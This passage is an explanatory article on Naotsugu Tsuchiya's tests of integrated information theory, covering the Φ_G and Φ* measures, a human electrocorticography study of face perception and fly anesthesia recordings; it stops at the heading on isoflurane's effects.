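# Naotsugu Tsuchiya's empirical tests of integrated information theory

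## What is integrated information, and how can it be measured from recordings?

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne, studies how brain activity relates to conscious experience. Much of this work concerns integrated information theory (IIT). Tsuchiya and colleagues have devised measures that draw on the theory and computed such measures from recordings of neurosurgical patients and fruit flies.

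Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first set out IIT in 2004. According to the theory, consciousness corresponds to the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. In *Qualia*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) stated two claims that an experimenter can hope to work with: the amount of integrated information is the quantity of consciousness, and the informational relationships within the system specify the quality of the experience. If the first claim is right, a brain in dreamless sleep should generate less integrated information than the same brain awake. If the second is right, seeing a face and seeing a house should correspond to differently organized relationships, even if the total amounts are the same.

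Tononi and colleagues have reworked the mathematics several times. A second version appeared in 2008, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented IIT 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) presented the fourth version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. The claims about quantity and quality stayed the same, but the formulas changed, so a system's value of integrated information depends on the version used. In IIT 4.0, for instance, the quantity of consciousness is a sum over every causal distinction and relation in the system's structure.

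### Obstacles to the exact calculation

All versions of the theory rely on partitions. To partition a system, the researcher divides it into parts and calculates how much information is lost when the parts' influences on each other are removed. The theory uses the partition that loses the least information, because a system is integrated only to the extent that every way of dividing it loses some. If a network consists of two halves with no connection between them, separating the halves loses nothing, so the network's integrated information is zero however active each half is.

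Finding the weakest link means trying the partitions one by one, and their number grows rapidly with network size. According to Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, a network of 8 nodes has 4,140 partitions, one of 10 nodes has 115,975, and one of 12 has more than 4.2 million. Researchers often restrict the search to cuts into two parts. A network of n nodes has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of these, which is 524,287 for 20 nodes, over half a billion for 30, and about 2 × 10³⁷ for 125 electrodes. IIT 3.0 requires even more computation because it repeats the analysis for every subset of the system's elements, both backward and forward in time.

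The other obstacle, which faster computers would not remove, is that the probabilities in IIT describe what a system would do from each of its possible states, with equal weight on every state. Albantakis and colleagues explicitly reject the observed distribution as a substitute, because it reflects how often an outside observer saw each state, not what the system is for itself. An experimenter would therefore have to put the brain into each state in turn and watch what came next. Thirty neurons have more than a billion joint states even if each can only fire or stay silent, and a living brain visits few of them. If two neurons always fire together during a recording, the recording cannot reveal which of them a third neuron responds to. Voltages also raise a problem of definition. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) point out in *Measuring Integrated Information* that "equally likely to be in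 any state" does not define a unique distribution for a continuous quantity without fixed limits.

Exact calculation is feasible for small systems of on–off elements. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) released the *PyPhi* software for it, and *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* uses that software to calculate the Φ of IIT 4.0 in local circuits. For larger recordings, researchers have mostly abandoned the hypothetical distribution and used the states the brain actually visited. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) did this in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* with a measure called Φ*, which expresses integration as a loss in decoding. Three members of the same team then tried a more general approach.

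### The full model and the disconnected model

*A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) describes a recording of N signals by their values at two moments. X = (x₁, …, x_N) represents the values at the first moment, called the past, and Y = (y₁, …, y_N) represents the values a fixed interval later, called the present. The full model, p(X,Y), is the actual probability of each combination of past and present values.

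Next comes a rival description from which certain influences are absent. Divide the system into parts P₁, …, P_m. A distribution q(X,Y) counts as a disconnected model if, for every part,

q(Y[P_i] | X) = q(Y[P_i] | X[P_i]).

Here X[P_i] and Y[P_i] are the past and present of part i. The equation means that once a part's own past is known, the past of the other parts doesn't help predict its present. Under q, the parts' past states may still correlate with one another, each part may influence its own future, and the parts' present states may correlate too.

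Many distributions satisfy the condition, and the framework picks the one nearest to p. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(X,Y) log [p(X,Y) / q(X,Y)],

which measures how badly q does as a description of events that really follow p. For each event it takes the ratio of the true probability to the one that q assigns, and it averages the logarithm of that ratio over events as often as they occur. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a coin that always lands heads, and a model on which the coin is fair. Heads has probability 1 in truth and ½ in the model, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also not a distance in the everyday sense, since swapping p and q generally changes the answer.

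Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the smallest divergence from p to any disconnected model:

Φ_G = min D(p‖q), over all q that satisfy the condition.

The name comes from information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points in a curved space. The disconnected models form a surface in that space, and Φ_G is the divergence from p to the closest point on the surface.

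Other surfaces yield other quantities, several of them much older. If the present must be independent of the past under q, so that q(X,Y) = q(X)q(Y), the smallest divergence is the mutual information I(X;Y), which is the average amount by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the present. If q lacks only the influence of one element's past on another's present, the smallest divergence is the transfer entropy from the first element to the second, given the past of all the rest. Stochastic interaction, which the mathematician Nihat Ay introduced in 2001, uses a stricter rule than Φ_G. Each part's present must depend only on its own past, and the parts' present states must also be independent of one another given the past.

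Oizumi and colleagues require any measure of integrated information to satisfy 0 ≤ Φ ≤ I(X;Y), because removing some of the influences from past to present should not destroy more information than all of them carry. Φ_G meets this requirement by construction. If the present ignores the past altogether in a model, then each part also ignores the other parts' past, so the independent models all lie on the Φ_G surface. The closest point on that surface therefore cannot be farther away than the closest independent model.

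### Two units and an exclusive-or

An example in the 2015 paper shows how the older quantities break the rule. Two binary units have past states x₁ and x₂, and all four combinations are equally likely. Their present states, y₁ and y₂, both equal the exclusive-or (XOR) of the past states, so both are 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match.

The present contains 1 bit of uncertainty, since y₁ and y₂ always agree and their shared value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The past determines that value, so the mutual information between past and present is 1 bit. Knowing x₂ alone doesn't help predict y₂, but knowing x₁ as well makes the prediction certain, so the transfer entropy from x₁ to y₂ is 1 bit. By symmetry, the transfer entropy from x₂ to y₁ is also 1 bit. The two sum to 2 bits, even though the system transmits only 1 bit in total.

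Oizumi and colleagues do not give the other two values, but their definitions determine them. For stochastic interaction, the closest permitted model sets y₁ and y₂ by separate fair coin tosses. It gives each of the four combinations that occur a probability of 1/16 instead of the true 1/4, so the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Φ_G cannot exceed the mutual information of 1 bit, and it cannot fall below either transfer entropy, because a model that lacks both cross-influences also lacks each one. These limits put Φ_G at exactly 1 bit. The closest disconnected model here sets y₁ and y₂ together by a single coin toss, regardless of the past.

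| Quantity | What the disconnected model lacks | Value in the XOR system |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | All influence of past on present | 1 bit |
| Two transfer entropies, added | One cross-influence at a time | 2 bits |
| Stochastic interaction | Cross-influences, and any remaining link between present states | 2 bits |
| Φ_G | Cross-influences only | 1 bit |

The three published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (2016). Its abstract keeps the same measure but motivates it with two problems that the preprint's abstract does not mention. First, quantifying interdependent influences separately and then adding them up, as with the two transfer entropies, overestimates the total. Second, a measure may count links that are not causal influences between the parts.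 Stochastic interaction can do this when two parts receive the same outside input at the same moment.

It is debatable whether 2 bits is too many for the XOR system, because nothing outside the system makes y₁ and y₂ agree. Their agreement comes entirely from the cross-influences that the measure is meant to capture. Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, recount a similar objection to the upper bound. The model behind mutual information keeps the correlation between present states, which can stand in for some of the causal influence that the model is meant to exclude. Langer and Ay keep the bound because a system whose present states share an outside influence, and whose past has no effect on its present, should score zero, but stochastic interaction gives it a positive score. This matters for brain recordings, where shared outside input is normal because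 electrodes miss most of the neurons that feed into the ones they pick up.

Langer and Ay have a different objection to the 2016 measure, which they call Φ_CIS (they use Φ_G for another quantity). The condition on q is a list of statistical independences, which in general doesn't correspond to any diagram of causes and effects. Some distributions that satisfy the list do not come from cutting connections in any real system. In one of their examples, the present state of one unit directly affects the present state of the other. If the closest model to p is one of these distributions, the measure misses part of the real influence. Langer and Ay propose a replacement that explicitly includes a hidden common cause. It never gives a smaller value than the 2016 measure, because it permits fewer disconnected models.

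### Prediction error in continuous signals

Voltages are continuous, and for them the framework becomes practical if the signals follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The full model is then a linear prediction, Y = AX + E. The matrix A holds the strength of each element's influence on each other element, and E is the error that remains. In the disconnected model, Y = A′X + E′, every entry of A′ that links different parts is zero. Oizumi and colleagues show that

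Φ_G = ½ log ( |Σ(E)′| / |Σ(E)| ).

Σ(E) is the covariance matrix of the errors in the full model and Σ(E)′ its counterpart in the disconnected one. The vertical bars denote the determinant, which condenses a covariance matrix into one number for the overall size of the error. Φ_G is thus the extra prediction error that results when each part has to forecast its future from its own past. If the cut makes the determinant four times as large, Φ_G is 1 bit. This brings the measure close to Granger causality, a standard statistical method in which one signal "causes" another if its past improves the forecast. (A later paper by the same three, introduced below, prints the fraction upside down, which would make Φ_G negative.)

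Mediano and colleagues use a two-element system that makes a good test case. Each element influences itself and the other with strength 0.4, and each receives random noise, which can be independent between the elements or correlated to any degree. The formulas give a mutual information between past and present of about 0.74 bits and a Φ_G of about 0.30 bits, and neither changes with the noise correlation. Stochastic interaction is just above Φ_G when the noise is independent, but rises to about 1.24 bits when the correlation reaches 0.9, well above the mutual information.

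Nobody knows a closed expression for A′, so a computer has to search for it step by step. For continuous signals that are not Gaussian, there is no known way to compute Φ_G. Because the framework uses observed states, the system does not have to pass through every possible state. Researchers still have to choose a partition, though, and the number of partitions grows just as fast as before.

### Observed dependence and causation

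Oizumi and colleagues call an influence "causal" if the past of one element helps to predict the present of another in the recorded data. They write that this does not necessarily mean physical causation. In *Geometry of Information Integration*, Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017) contrast this approach with IIT, which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. In Pearl's account, one finds out what a variable does by setting it from outside, whereas Φ_G is an observational measure, like Granger causality and transfer entropy.

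The difference can produce errors in a real recording. Suppose an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, and its signal reaches the first slightly before the second. The first neuron's past will then help predict the second's present, and Φ_G will include an influence between them even though they are not connected. Φ_G excludes common input that reaches both neurons at the same time, but not common input that reaches one later than the other. An experimenter who stimulated only the first neuron would see that the second did not respond.

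### How the candidate measures compare

Φ_G joined many existing measures of integrated information. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified hundreds of possible definitions and found that only a handful met a few reasonable requirements. Φ_G falls outside that classification.

Amari and colleagues described four measures in one geometric framework: stochastic interaction, Φ_G, the decoding-based Φ*, and a measure based on deleting the cross-links from a diagram of the system. The diagram-based measure respects the upper bound, but in the Gaussian case its closest model still contains cross-influences in the matrix A, so it does not isolate the influence between parts as it should. They proved that stochastic interaction is never smaller than Φ_G, and that neither stochastic interaction nor Φ* is ever smaller than the diagram-based measure. They gave no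 such ordering between Φ_G and Φ*, so a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other. They preferred Φ_G because it is closest to IIT's original purpose of quantifying causal influence between parts.

Mediano and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion. They simulated linear Gaussian networks, mostly of eight nodes, and compared six measures while varying the wiring, the strength of the connections and the correlation of the noise. To keep the comparison fair, they divided every network into equal halves and used the cut with the smallest loss. No two measures agreed across all the analyses. Φ_G mainly followed the overall strength of coupling, and its ranking of six network designs was identical to that given by plain mutual information between past and present. In random networks with a fixed overall coupling strength, Φ_G kept rising as the density of connections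 increased, whereas the other five measures were highest at an intermediate density. But like several of the others, Φ_G peaked at intermediate levels of average correlation between nodes.

The disagreement is partly about what a measure should capture. In the two-element system, Mediano and colleagues want integrated information to approach zero as the noise becomes perfectly correlated, because the two elements then become copies of each other and the whole adds nothing to either. Φ* does this, but Φ_G does not, because Oizumi and colleagues designed it to be unaffected by shared noise. Mediano and colleagues want a blend of integration and independence among the parts, which earlier versions of IIT emphasized, whereas Φ_G isolates the parts' influence on each other. The simulations also soften one of the 2015 paper's criticisms. Oizumi and colleagues had faulted causal density, which they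 took to be the sum of the pairwise influences, for exceeding the mutual information. Mediano and colleagues define it as an average, and with that definition it stays within the bound. In the XOR system it is 1 bit, the same as Φ_G.

Toker and Sommer computed Φ_G from one minute of electrocorticography (ECoG), recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, in each of two macaque monkeys, with 125 electrodes over the left hemisphere. To avoid trying every partition, they grouped electrodes by the correlations between their signals and computed Φ_G only for the cuts that this grouping suggested. When comparing cuts, they divided the loss by the entropy of the smaller part, since otherwise the search tends to split off a single electrode. On sets of 14 electrodes, where an exhaustive search is possible, the shortcut found the correct cut in 46 of 112 sets for one monkey and 67 of 112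 for the other, and the average error in the normalized value was at most 0.0002 bits. On the full set of electrodes, the cut it found separated sensory areas at the back of the brain from association areas toward the front. There are too many partitions to check that result exhaustively, and in one monkey a slower method that ran for ten days found two quite different cuts with marginally lower values.

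That study examined cortical layout and network efficiency and did not compare conscious with unconscious states. Research on loss of consciousness has tended to use other measures. For example, *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* reports reductions in a measure called Φ_R, both under anesthesia and in patients with disorders of consciousness. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) have since offered another unifying framework in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. Tsuchiya's own experiments did not use Φ_G either. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, computed Φ* from recordings of patients looking at pictures. Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure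 collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, applied the definitions of IIT 3.0 to small groups of channels in the fly brain.

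## Does integrated information track what a person sees?

According to IIT, a conscious experience has the same structure as the integrated information that the brain generates at that moment. Haun and colleagues predicted from this claim that similar percepts should come with similar patterns of integrated information, which they could check in human patients. A percept is what a person consciously sees, as opposed to the image on the retina, so if the percept changes while the image stays the same, the pattern should change too.

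They illustrate the idea with a face, though they admit the example is an enormous simplification. Suppose one population of neurons responds to eyes, another to noses, another to mouths, and a fourth to groups of features. When a person sees a face, the mouth population might be moderately integrated with the nose population, strongly with the group population, and hardly at all with the eye population. A list of which combinations are integrated, and how strongly, would mirror how the parts of the face are bound together in the experience.

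### Decoding the past from the present

The study used Φ*, which Oizumi and colleagues introduced in 2016. As before, X is the past state of the recorded signals and Y is the present state. The calculation starts with entropy, the uncertainty about the system's state. For n channels with Gaussian signals,

H(Y) = ½ log |Σ(Y)| + ½ n log (2πe),

where Σ(Y) is the covariance matrix of the voltages. The more widely the voltages range, and the less they move together, the higher the entropy. The mutual information between past and present is then

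I = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

with the past state a few milliseconds before the present one.

Some of that information only connects each part with its own past. In 2011, Barrett and Seth proposed removing it by calculating the mutual information within each part and subtracting the total from I, but this fails when the parts carry the same signal. If two channels are always identical and each carries 1 bit about its own past, the whole also carries 1 bit, so the subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Oizumi and colleagues got negative values with this method at short time lags in recordings from the brain surface of an awake monkey.

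Their alternative treats mutual information as a decoding problem. A decoder receives the present state and has to infer the past one. If it uses the true probabilities p(Y | X), it can extract all of I. Now suppose that it uses a false model, in which each part depends only on its own past and the parts are otherwise independent:

q(Y | X) = p(Y[P₁] | X[P₁]) × … × p(Y[P_m] | X[P_m]).

This is called mismatched decoding, because the data still follow p while the decoder assumes q. The information it can still extract is I*, the largest value over β of

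Σ p(X,Y) log q(Y | X)^β − Σ p(Y) log [ Σ p(X) q(Y | X)^β ],

where the sum in square brackets runs over past states. The exponent β adjusts how sharply the decoder relies on the false model, and taking the maximum gives the decoder the best result it can get from that model. If q equals p, the best β is 1 and I* equals I. Integrated information is the loss:

Φ* = I − I*.

Φ* always lies between zero and I. For the identical channels it is zero, because the decoder loses no information by ignoring one of two copies. In the XOR system described earlier, each unit's own past is useless for decoding, so I* is zero and Φ* is 1 bit, the same as Φ_G.

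Treating the signals as Gaussian makes it possible to compute all these quantities from covariances and to find β by solving a quadratic equation, without the step-by-step search that Φ_G requires. However, the result ignores any dependence between channels that covariances do not capture.

The last step is to find the weakest partition. Four channels can be divided in 14 ways, and Haun and colleagues calculated Φ* for each. To compare partitions with different numbers and sizes of parts, they normalized each Φ* by dividing it by (m − 1) times the entropy of the part with the lowest entropy, where m is the number of parts. They chose the partition with the smallest normalized value and reported its Φ* without the normalization. This normalization comes from the 2008 version of IIT, which deals with discrete states. Oizumi and colleagues had warned that it may not suit continuous signals,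 whose entropy can be negative. The entropy of a voltage also depends on the unit of measurement, so changing the unit could in principle change which partition is chosen. Pairs of channels don't have this problem because a pair can be divided in only one way.

### How close Φ* comes to the theory's own quantity

Oizumi and colleagues proved that Φ* equals the integrated information of the 2008 theory if every past state is equally likely. Its relation to IIT 3.0 is looser. In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) simulated networks of three to six on–off units, for which they could calculate the Φ of IIT 3.0 exactly. They compared Φ* with the highest Φ each network reached in any state and found a rank correlation of 0.816, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the networks in the same order. A count of the states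 each network can reach correlated with the highest Φ about as strongly, at 0.827. A low Φ* was a good sign of a low Φ, but a high Φ* did not reliably indicate a high Φ. Nilsen and colleagues could not say whether the relation holds in larger systems.

That comparison uses one number per network. Haun and colleagues wanted to study the quality of an experience, so they calculated Φ* for every subset of two or more channels in a group of four. Four channels have six pairs, four triplets and one full set, so the Φ*-pattern consists of 11 values.

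Φ* can fall when a channel is added, whereas entropy and mutual information grow roughly in proportion to the number of channels. If channel B interacts only weakly with A, C and D, for example, the weakest cut through all four separates B from the others, and less information can be lost across that cut than across any cut through A, C and D alone.

### Patients and tasks

The six patients were being monitored for epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains. All six had a grid over the side of one temporal lobe. Five also had strips on the underside of the brain, which includes the fusiform gyrus, a fold of cortex that responds strongly to faces. Not every patient did every task, and there were 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode array. For each combination, the researchers moved a four-channel window across the array and calculated Φ*-patterns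 at every position. They used 200-millisecond stretches of signal and lags of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 milliseconds between past and present.

The main task used continuous flash suppression, a technique that Tsuchiya and the neuroscientist Christof Koch introduced in 2005. The experimenter shows a picture to one eye and a rapid series of colorful patterns to the other, and the patterns often keep the picture out of awareness. Each trial had two brief intervals, about a second apart. Both had the flashing patterns, but only one had a face. The patient said which interval had the face and then rated its visibility from 1 (a complete guess) to 4 (clearly visible). Haun and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and 4 as seen and 1 and 2 as unseen.

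The faces appeared at three contrasts, and patient 153's trials show why contrast matters. The counts for this patient are sums of the hits and misses that Haun and colleagues give for each rating.

| Contrast of the face | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 trials | 6 trials |
| 25% | 31 trials | 33 trials |
| 12.5% | 8 trials | 56 trials |

At 25% contrast, the display was the same on every trial, and the patient saw the face about half the time. On the 33 unseen trials, the patient picked the correct interval 18 times, close to the rate of guessing. A pattern that separates seen from unseen trials at this contrast cannot be due to a difference in the stimulus. If trials at all contrasts were pooled, the seen trials would mostly have strong images and the unseen trials faint ones, so any difference in brain activity could reflect the image.

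In the second task, backward masking, a face appeared for about 13 milliseconds in one of four positions, and visual noise covered all four after a delay of 13 to 213 milliseconds. Instead of asking the patients to rate visibility, the researchers assumed that they had seen the face if they identified both its position and its expression, which would happen by luck once in 12 trials, and that they had not seen it if they got the position wrong. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human skull, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of such tasks. The mask usually comes sooner on unseen trials, so seen and unseen trials differ in what is displayed as well as in what the person sees.

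In the third task, nothing hid the pictures. Upright and inverted faces, houses, tools and colorful patterns each appeared for half a second, and patients watched for a repeated category or for a change in the central cross. Most trials required no response.

### One patient's response to faces

Patient 153 had electrodes over the right fusiform gyrus and completed all three tasks. When a clearly visible face appeared, entropy and mutual information fell within a few hundred milliseconds in most subsets of the four channels there. But Φ* stayed near zero in most subsets, fell in BCD, and rose in BD and ACD. Between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the face appeared, ACD had the highest Φ* of all 11 subsets, including the full set.

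Much the same pattern appeared when the patient saw a face in 94 trials of flash suppression, 68 of backward masking and 81 of unmasked viewing. The values were lower on trials without a visible face, and in flash suppression the peak moved to another triplet, ABC, whose value hardly changed with whether the patient saw a face. Pressing a button to report a face probably did not produce the pattern, because it also appeared in unmasked trials, most of which required no press. The timing of the mask cannot fully explain the pattern either. Among masking trials with delays under 100 milliseconds, the researchers found it in the 21 where the patient had seen the face but not in the 10 where the patient had missed it.

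Haun and colleagues then divided this patient's data into 364 bins of three trials each. The Φ*-patterns for visible faces clustered together, apart from those for other percepts. Patterns of entropy and mutual information from the same channels appeared to cluster less well. Haun and colleagues made these comparisons by eye and describe them as merely suggestive.

### Comparison across patients

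For the whole group, they measured how well each kind of pattern separated the percepts. They used 70% of the bins to find the center of each category and checked whether the remaining bins lay near the right center. The score, AUC, is the probability that a bin from the category lies closer to its center than a bin from outside does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They call the method unsupervised, although it uses the patients' answers to locate the centers. It does not tune weights as an ordinary decoder does. They wanted to know whether the patterns already resembled one another as the percepts did, and a decoder free to reweight the channels could not have shown this.

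Scores at most recording positions were at chance. Most of the scores above 0.6 came from Φ*-patterns. This count doesn't depend on choosing particular positions, but a measure could also produce most of the highest scores just because its scores varied more between positions.

The main analysis therefore took one position from each of the 22 combinations. Φ*-patterns grouped the percepts better than patterns of mutual information or entropy (main effect of pattern type F = 15.3, p < .001, and p < .001 for each of the two comparisons with Φ*). Mutual information and entropy did not differ. The advantage of Φ* was modest, and average scores for all three measures were below about 0.70. Scores also differed far more between patients (F = 47.8) than between measures. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the analysis treated the 22 combinations as independent although they came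 from only six patients, and it included successive, overlapping stretches of signal from each combination.

The three measures ranked in the same order when the stimuli were identical. Three patients had enough flash-suppression trials at the middle contrast, and in all three, Φ*-patterns distinguished seen from unseen faces best. If the measures were equally good, Φ* would come first in all three patients by chance about 1 time in 27. This comparison is the most relevant evidence in the study, but it comes from half of an already small group.

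### Did the choice of positions favor Φ*?

The researchers chose the position and time lag at which Φ*, averaged over all pictures, rose most after a picture appeared. This rule does not depend on whether the picture was a face, so it does not guarantee the result. But positions with a larger rise in Φ* also tended to have more accurate Φ*-patterns, and Haun and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have given Φ* an unfair advantage. They repeated the analysis at positions chosen by the largest or smallest change in mutual information or entropy. Φ* still scored highest, but the scores dropped, with averages below about 0.60 in the plotted results. The size of the effect therefore depended partly on the original rule.

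In a second control, the researchers used only the entropy and mutual information of each channel by itself, and the match with the percepts disappeared. They conclude that interactions between channels are critical. The control rules out the simple account that each channel's own variability is enough to identify the percept. It does not show that integrated information tracks percepts better than other measures of interaction, because the study did not test others, such as Granger causality or Φ_G. Mediano and colleagues found that such measures often disagree, so the others might have done better or worse than Φ*.

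Haun and colleagues also offer a more mundane explanation. The calculation first discards activity that doesn't persist over the time lag, then discards persistence that stays within single parts. If the discarded portion is mostly noise, the remainder will be easier to classify, whether or not it is related to the structure of experience.

More conventional signals also carry information about the percept. *Intracranial markers of conscious face perception in humans*, by Baroni, van Kempen, Kawasaki and colleagues including Tsuchiya, used recordings from the same project. It reports that the frequency content of the signals distinguished seen from unseen faces, both on the side of the temporal lobe and on its underside. Stockart and colleagues add that the strength of high-frequency activity in the fusiform gyrus followed the visibility ratings more closely than it followed the contrast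 of the face. An experimenter who only wants to know whether a patient saw a face therefore does not need Φ*. Haun and colleagues reply that a successful decoder shows that the information is available to an experimenter, but does not help explain why one set of weights should feel different from another. IIT proposes an explanation for the Φ*-pattern, because it links the pattern to experience in advance. That is a reason to be interested in the pattern, but it depends on the theory and so cannot be evidence for it.

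### What the recordings leave out

Haun and colleagues state that their procedure is not a direct test of IIT. One reason is that each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, while the structure relevant to the theory may exist among a few neurons or at an even finer level. Another is that, under IIT, a local pattern belongs to an experience only if it is part of a much larger structure that spans several cortical regions, and the study did not measure that structure. The electrodes were placed for medical reasons, so the selected positions ranged from the fusiform gyrus to the parietal lobe, and the researchers could not tell which feature of a face, if any, a given channel responded to.

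The group analysis also sorted percepts into only two categories per task, such as seen face and anything else, and counted upright and inverted faces as the same. The claim that experience and integrated information share a structure requires much more than separating two categories. If a house looks more like a tool than like a face, its pattern of integrated information should also be closer to the tool's than to the face's. Testing this requires measuring how similar the percepts seem to the person who has them, which the study did not do. Its result is consistent with a shared structure, but also with Φ* merely picking up some activity that accompanies seeing a face.

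No one appears to have replicated the 2017 study. It is the only one based on integrated information in Stockart and colleagues' list of electrode studies of conscious vision, which drew on 37 articles published between 2001 and 2025. Their search was not systematic, so it may have missed others. Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, still cite the 2017 study as their example of linking an estimated structure to the contents of consciousness.

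Tsuchiya has since concentrated on the missing half of the comparison, in a research program called Qualia Structure. Participants judge how similar pairs of experiences are, such as two colors, and the researchers use many such judgments to map the experiences. In the chapter *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, describe the program's more ambitious goal of relating these maps to information structures computed from neural data. They also see a limit to the program, because similarity judgments describe an experience only by its relations to others, so two experiences with matching positions on their maps need not be the same. They argue that IIT has to describe the structure of a single experience in its own right.

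As a next step, Haun and colleagues had instead suggested keeping the stimulus constant while the level of consciousness changes. They expected similar patterns in dreams and wakefulness, but much lower values in dreamless sleep and deep anesthesia.

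## Does integrated information fall when a fly is anesthetized?

In a 2021 paper, Leung and colleagues compared two levels of arousal instead of two percepts. They calculated the quantities of IIT 3.0 from recordings of 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under the anesthetic gas isoflurane. They expected Φ, the theory's single number for a whole system, to fall under anesthesia because IIT treats it as the amount of consciousness. They also expected the φ values of the subsets within the system to fall. IIT does not explicitly predict this second change, but the researchers reasoned that a lower level of consciousness generally goes with poorer contents.

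### Why flies?

A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, compared with about 100 billion in a human. A single probe can record from a fly's eye and the center of its brain at once, in more detail than any non-invasive method allows in people. Isoflurane makes both flies and mammals unresponsive, and some of its effects on neurons appear to be the same across species.

Leung and colleagues say they cannot be sure flies are conscious. They cite evidence that flies have attention and working memory and can bind separate features, and they argue that researchers have to infer consciousness in any animal from such similarities to humans. They say their results can neither confirm nor refute IIT, because of this uncertainty and because they could not apply every part of the theory.

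One of their questions doesn't depend on whether flies are conscious. Many biologists regard the fly brain as largely feedforward, meaning that signals travel mostly from the eyes toward the center. Φ should be zero in a purely feedforward brain.

### The recordings

The recordings came from Cohen, Zalucki and colleagues' *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing* (2016). They glued each fly to a tungsten rod and inserted a probe with 16 electrodes through its eye. The electrodes were 25 micrometers apart and covered about half of the brain. Subtracting the signals of neighboring electrodes produced 15 local field potentials (LFPs), or channels, each summing the activity of many nearby neurons.

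Each fly first received plain air and then 0.6% isoflurane. In plain air, the flies moved their legs and abdomen in response to air puffs. They stopped responding under isoflurane and started again once the gas was gone. Leung and colleagues split 18 seconds of rest from each condition into eight epochs of 2.25 seconds. Within each epoch, they counted a channel as "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise, which gave 2,250 readings per channel. This step discards the size of the voltage swings, so weaker signals alone cannot explain a drop in Φ.

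Calculating Φ for all 15 channels together would have taken too long, so the researchers calculated it for four at a time, covering all 1,365 possible groups.

### The calculation of φ

The study illustrates the method with two channels, A and B, which have four joint states: both off, only A on, only B on, and both on. For each state, the researchers counted how often each channel was on 4 milliseconds later. These frequencies form a transition probability matrix, a table with one row per state and one column per channel. In the example, the entry for A in the "both off" row is 0.43, which means A was on 43% of the time 4 milliseconds after both channels were off. With four channels, the table has 16 rows and four columns.

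Suppose that A is off now. The software then calculates how much this constrains the future of A, of B, or of both together. In IIT, A is the mechanism, and the purview is the set of channels whose future it constrains. For each purview, the software compares the predicted probabilities with those that remain after it replaces a connection with random noise. If there are several ways to disconnect the mechanism from the purview, it uses the one that changes the probabilities least. It measures the change with the earth mover's distance, which treats each set of probabilities as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. For a single on–off channel, this is the difference in the probability that the channel is on.

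A's effect on itself is 0.0632, so A being off changes the probability that it will be off 4 milliseconds later by about 6 percentage points. Its effect on B is 0.0191. Its effect on A and B together is also 0.0191, because the least damaging disconnection removes A's influence on B but keeps its influence on itself. IIT counts only the largest of the three values, so A's effect is 0.0632.

The software then does the same for the past, to find how much A's current state constrains what the channels were doing 4 milliseconds earlier. A's φ is the smaller of the two results:

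φ = min(φ_cause, φ_effect).

A channel that influences others but receives no influence from within the system therefore has a φ of zero, and so does one that only receives influence. The same steps give a φ for B and for the pair AB.

### From φ to Φ

To calculate Φ, the software splits the channels into two groups and cuts the influences in one direction only, such as those from B to A. It recalculates the causes and effects of every mechanism and adds up how much they have changed:

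Φ = min Σ φ(M) × D(M), over all one-way cuts.

M stands for each mechanism in turn, and D(M) is the earth mover's distance between its probability distributions before and after the cut. If the cut reduces a mechanism's φ, the lost φ counts as moved to a distribution that carries no information. In the two-channel example, the cut from B to A changes the least.

This is why Φ is zero in a purely feedforward system. If A influences B but B never influences A, cutting the influence from B to A changes nothing, so the sum for that cut is zero, and Φ is the smallest sum. Individual φ values can still be positive in such a system, since a channel that predicts its own future has a cause and an effect in itself, so evidence of feedback has to come from Φ.

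Φ and φ depend on the system's current state. Leung and colleagues calculated them for each of the 16 states of a four-channel group and averaged the results, weighting each state by how often it occurred.

They called the set of φ values for a group of channels its integrated information structure (IIS). Four channels give 15 values: four for single channels, six for pairs, four for triplets and one for the full set. The Φ*-pattern in the human study had only 11 because it left out single channels. IIT's cause-effect structure also includes which channels each mechanism constrains and the probability distributions involved, and its transition probabilities come from putting the system into each state. Two groups of channels could have the same IIS even if their mechanisms constrained different channels.

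### Effects of isoflurane

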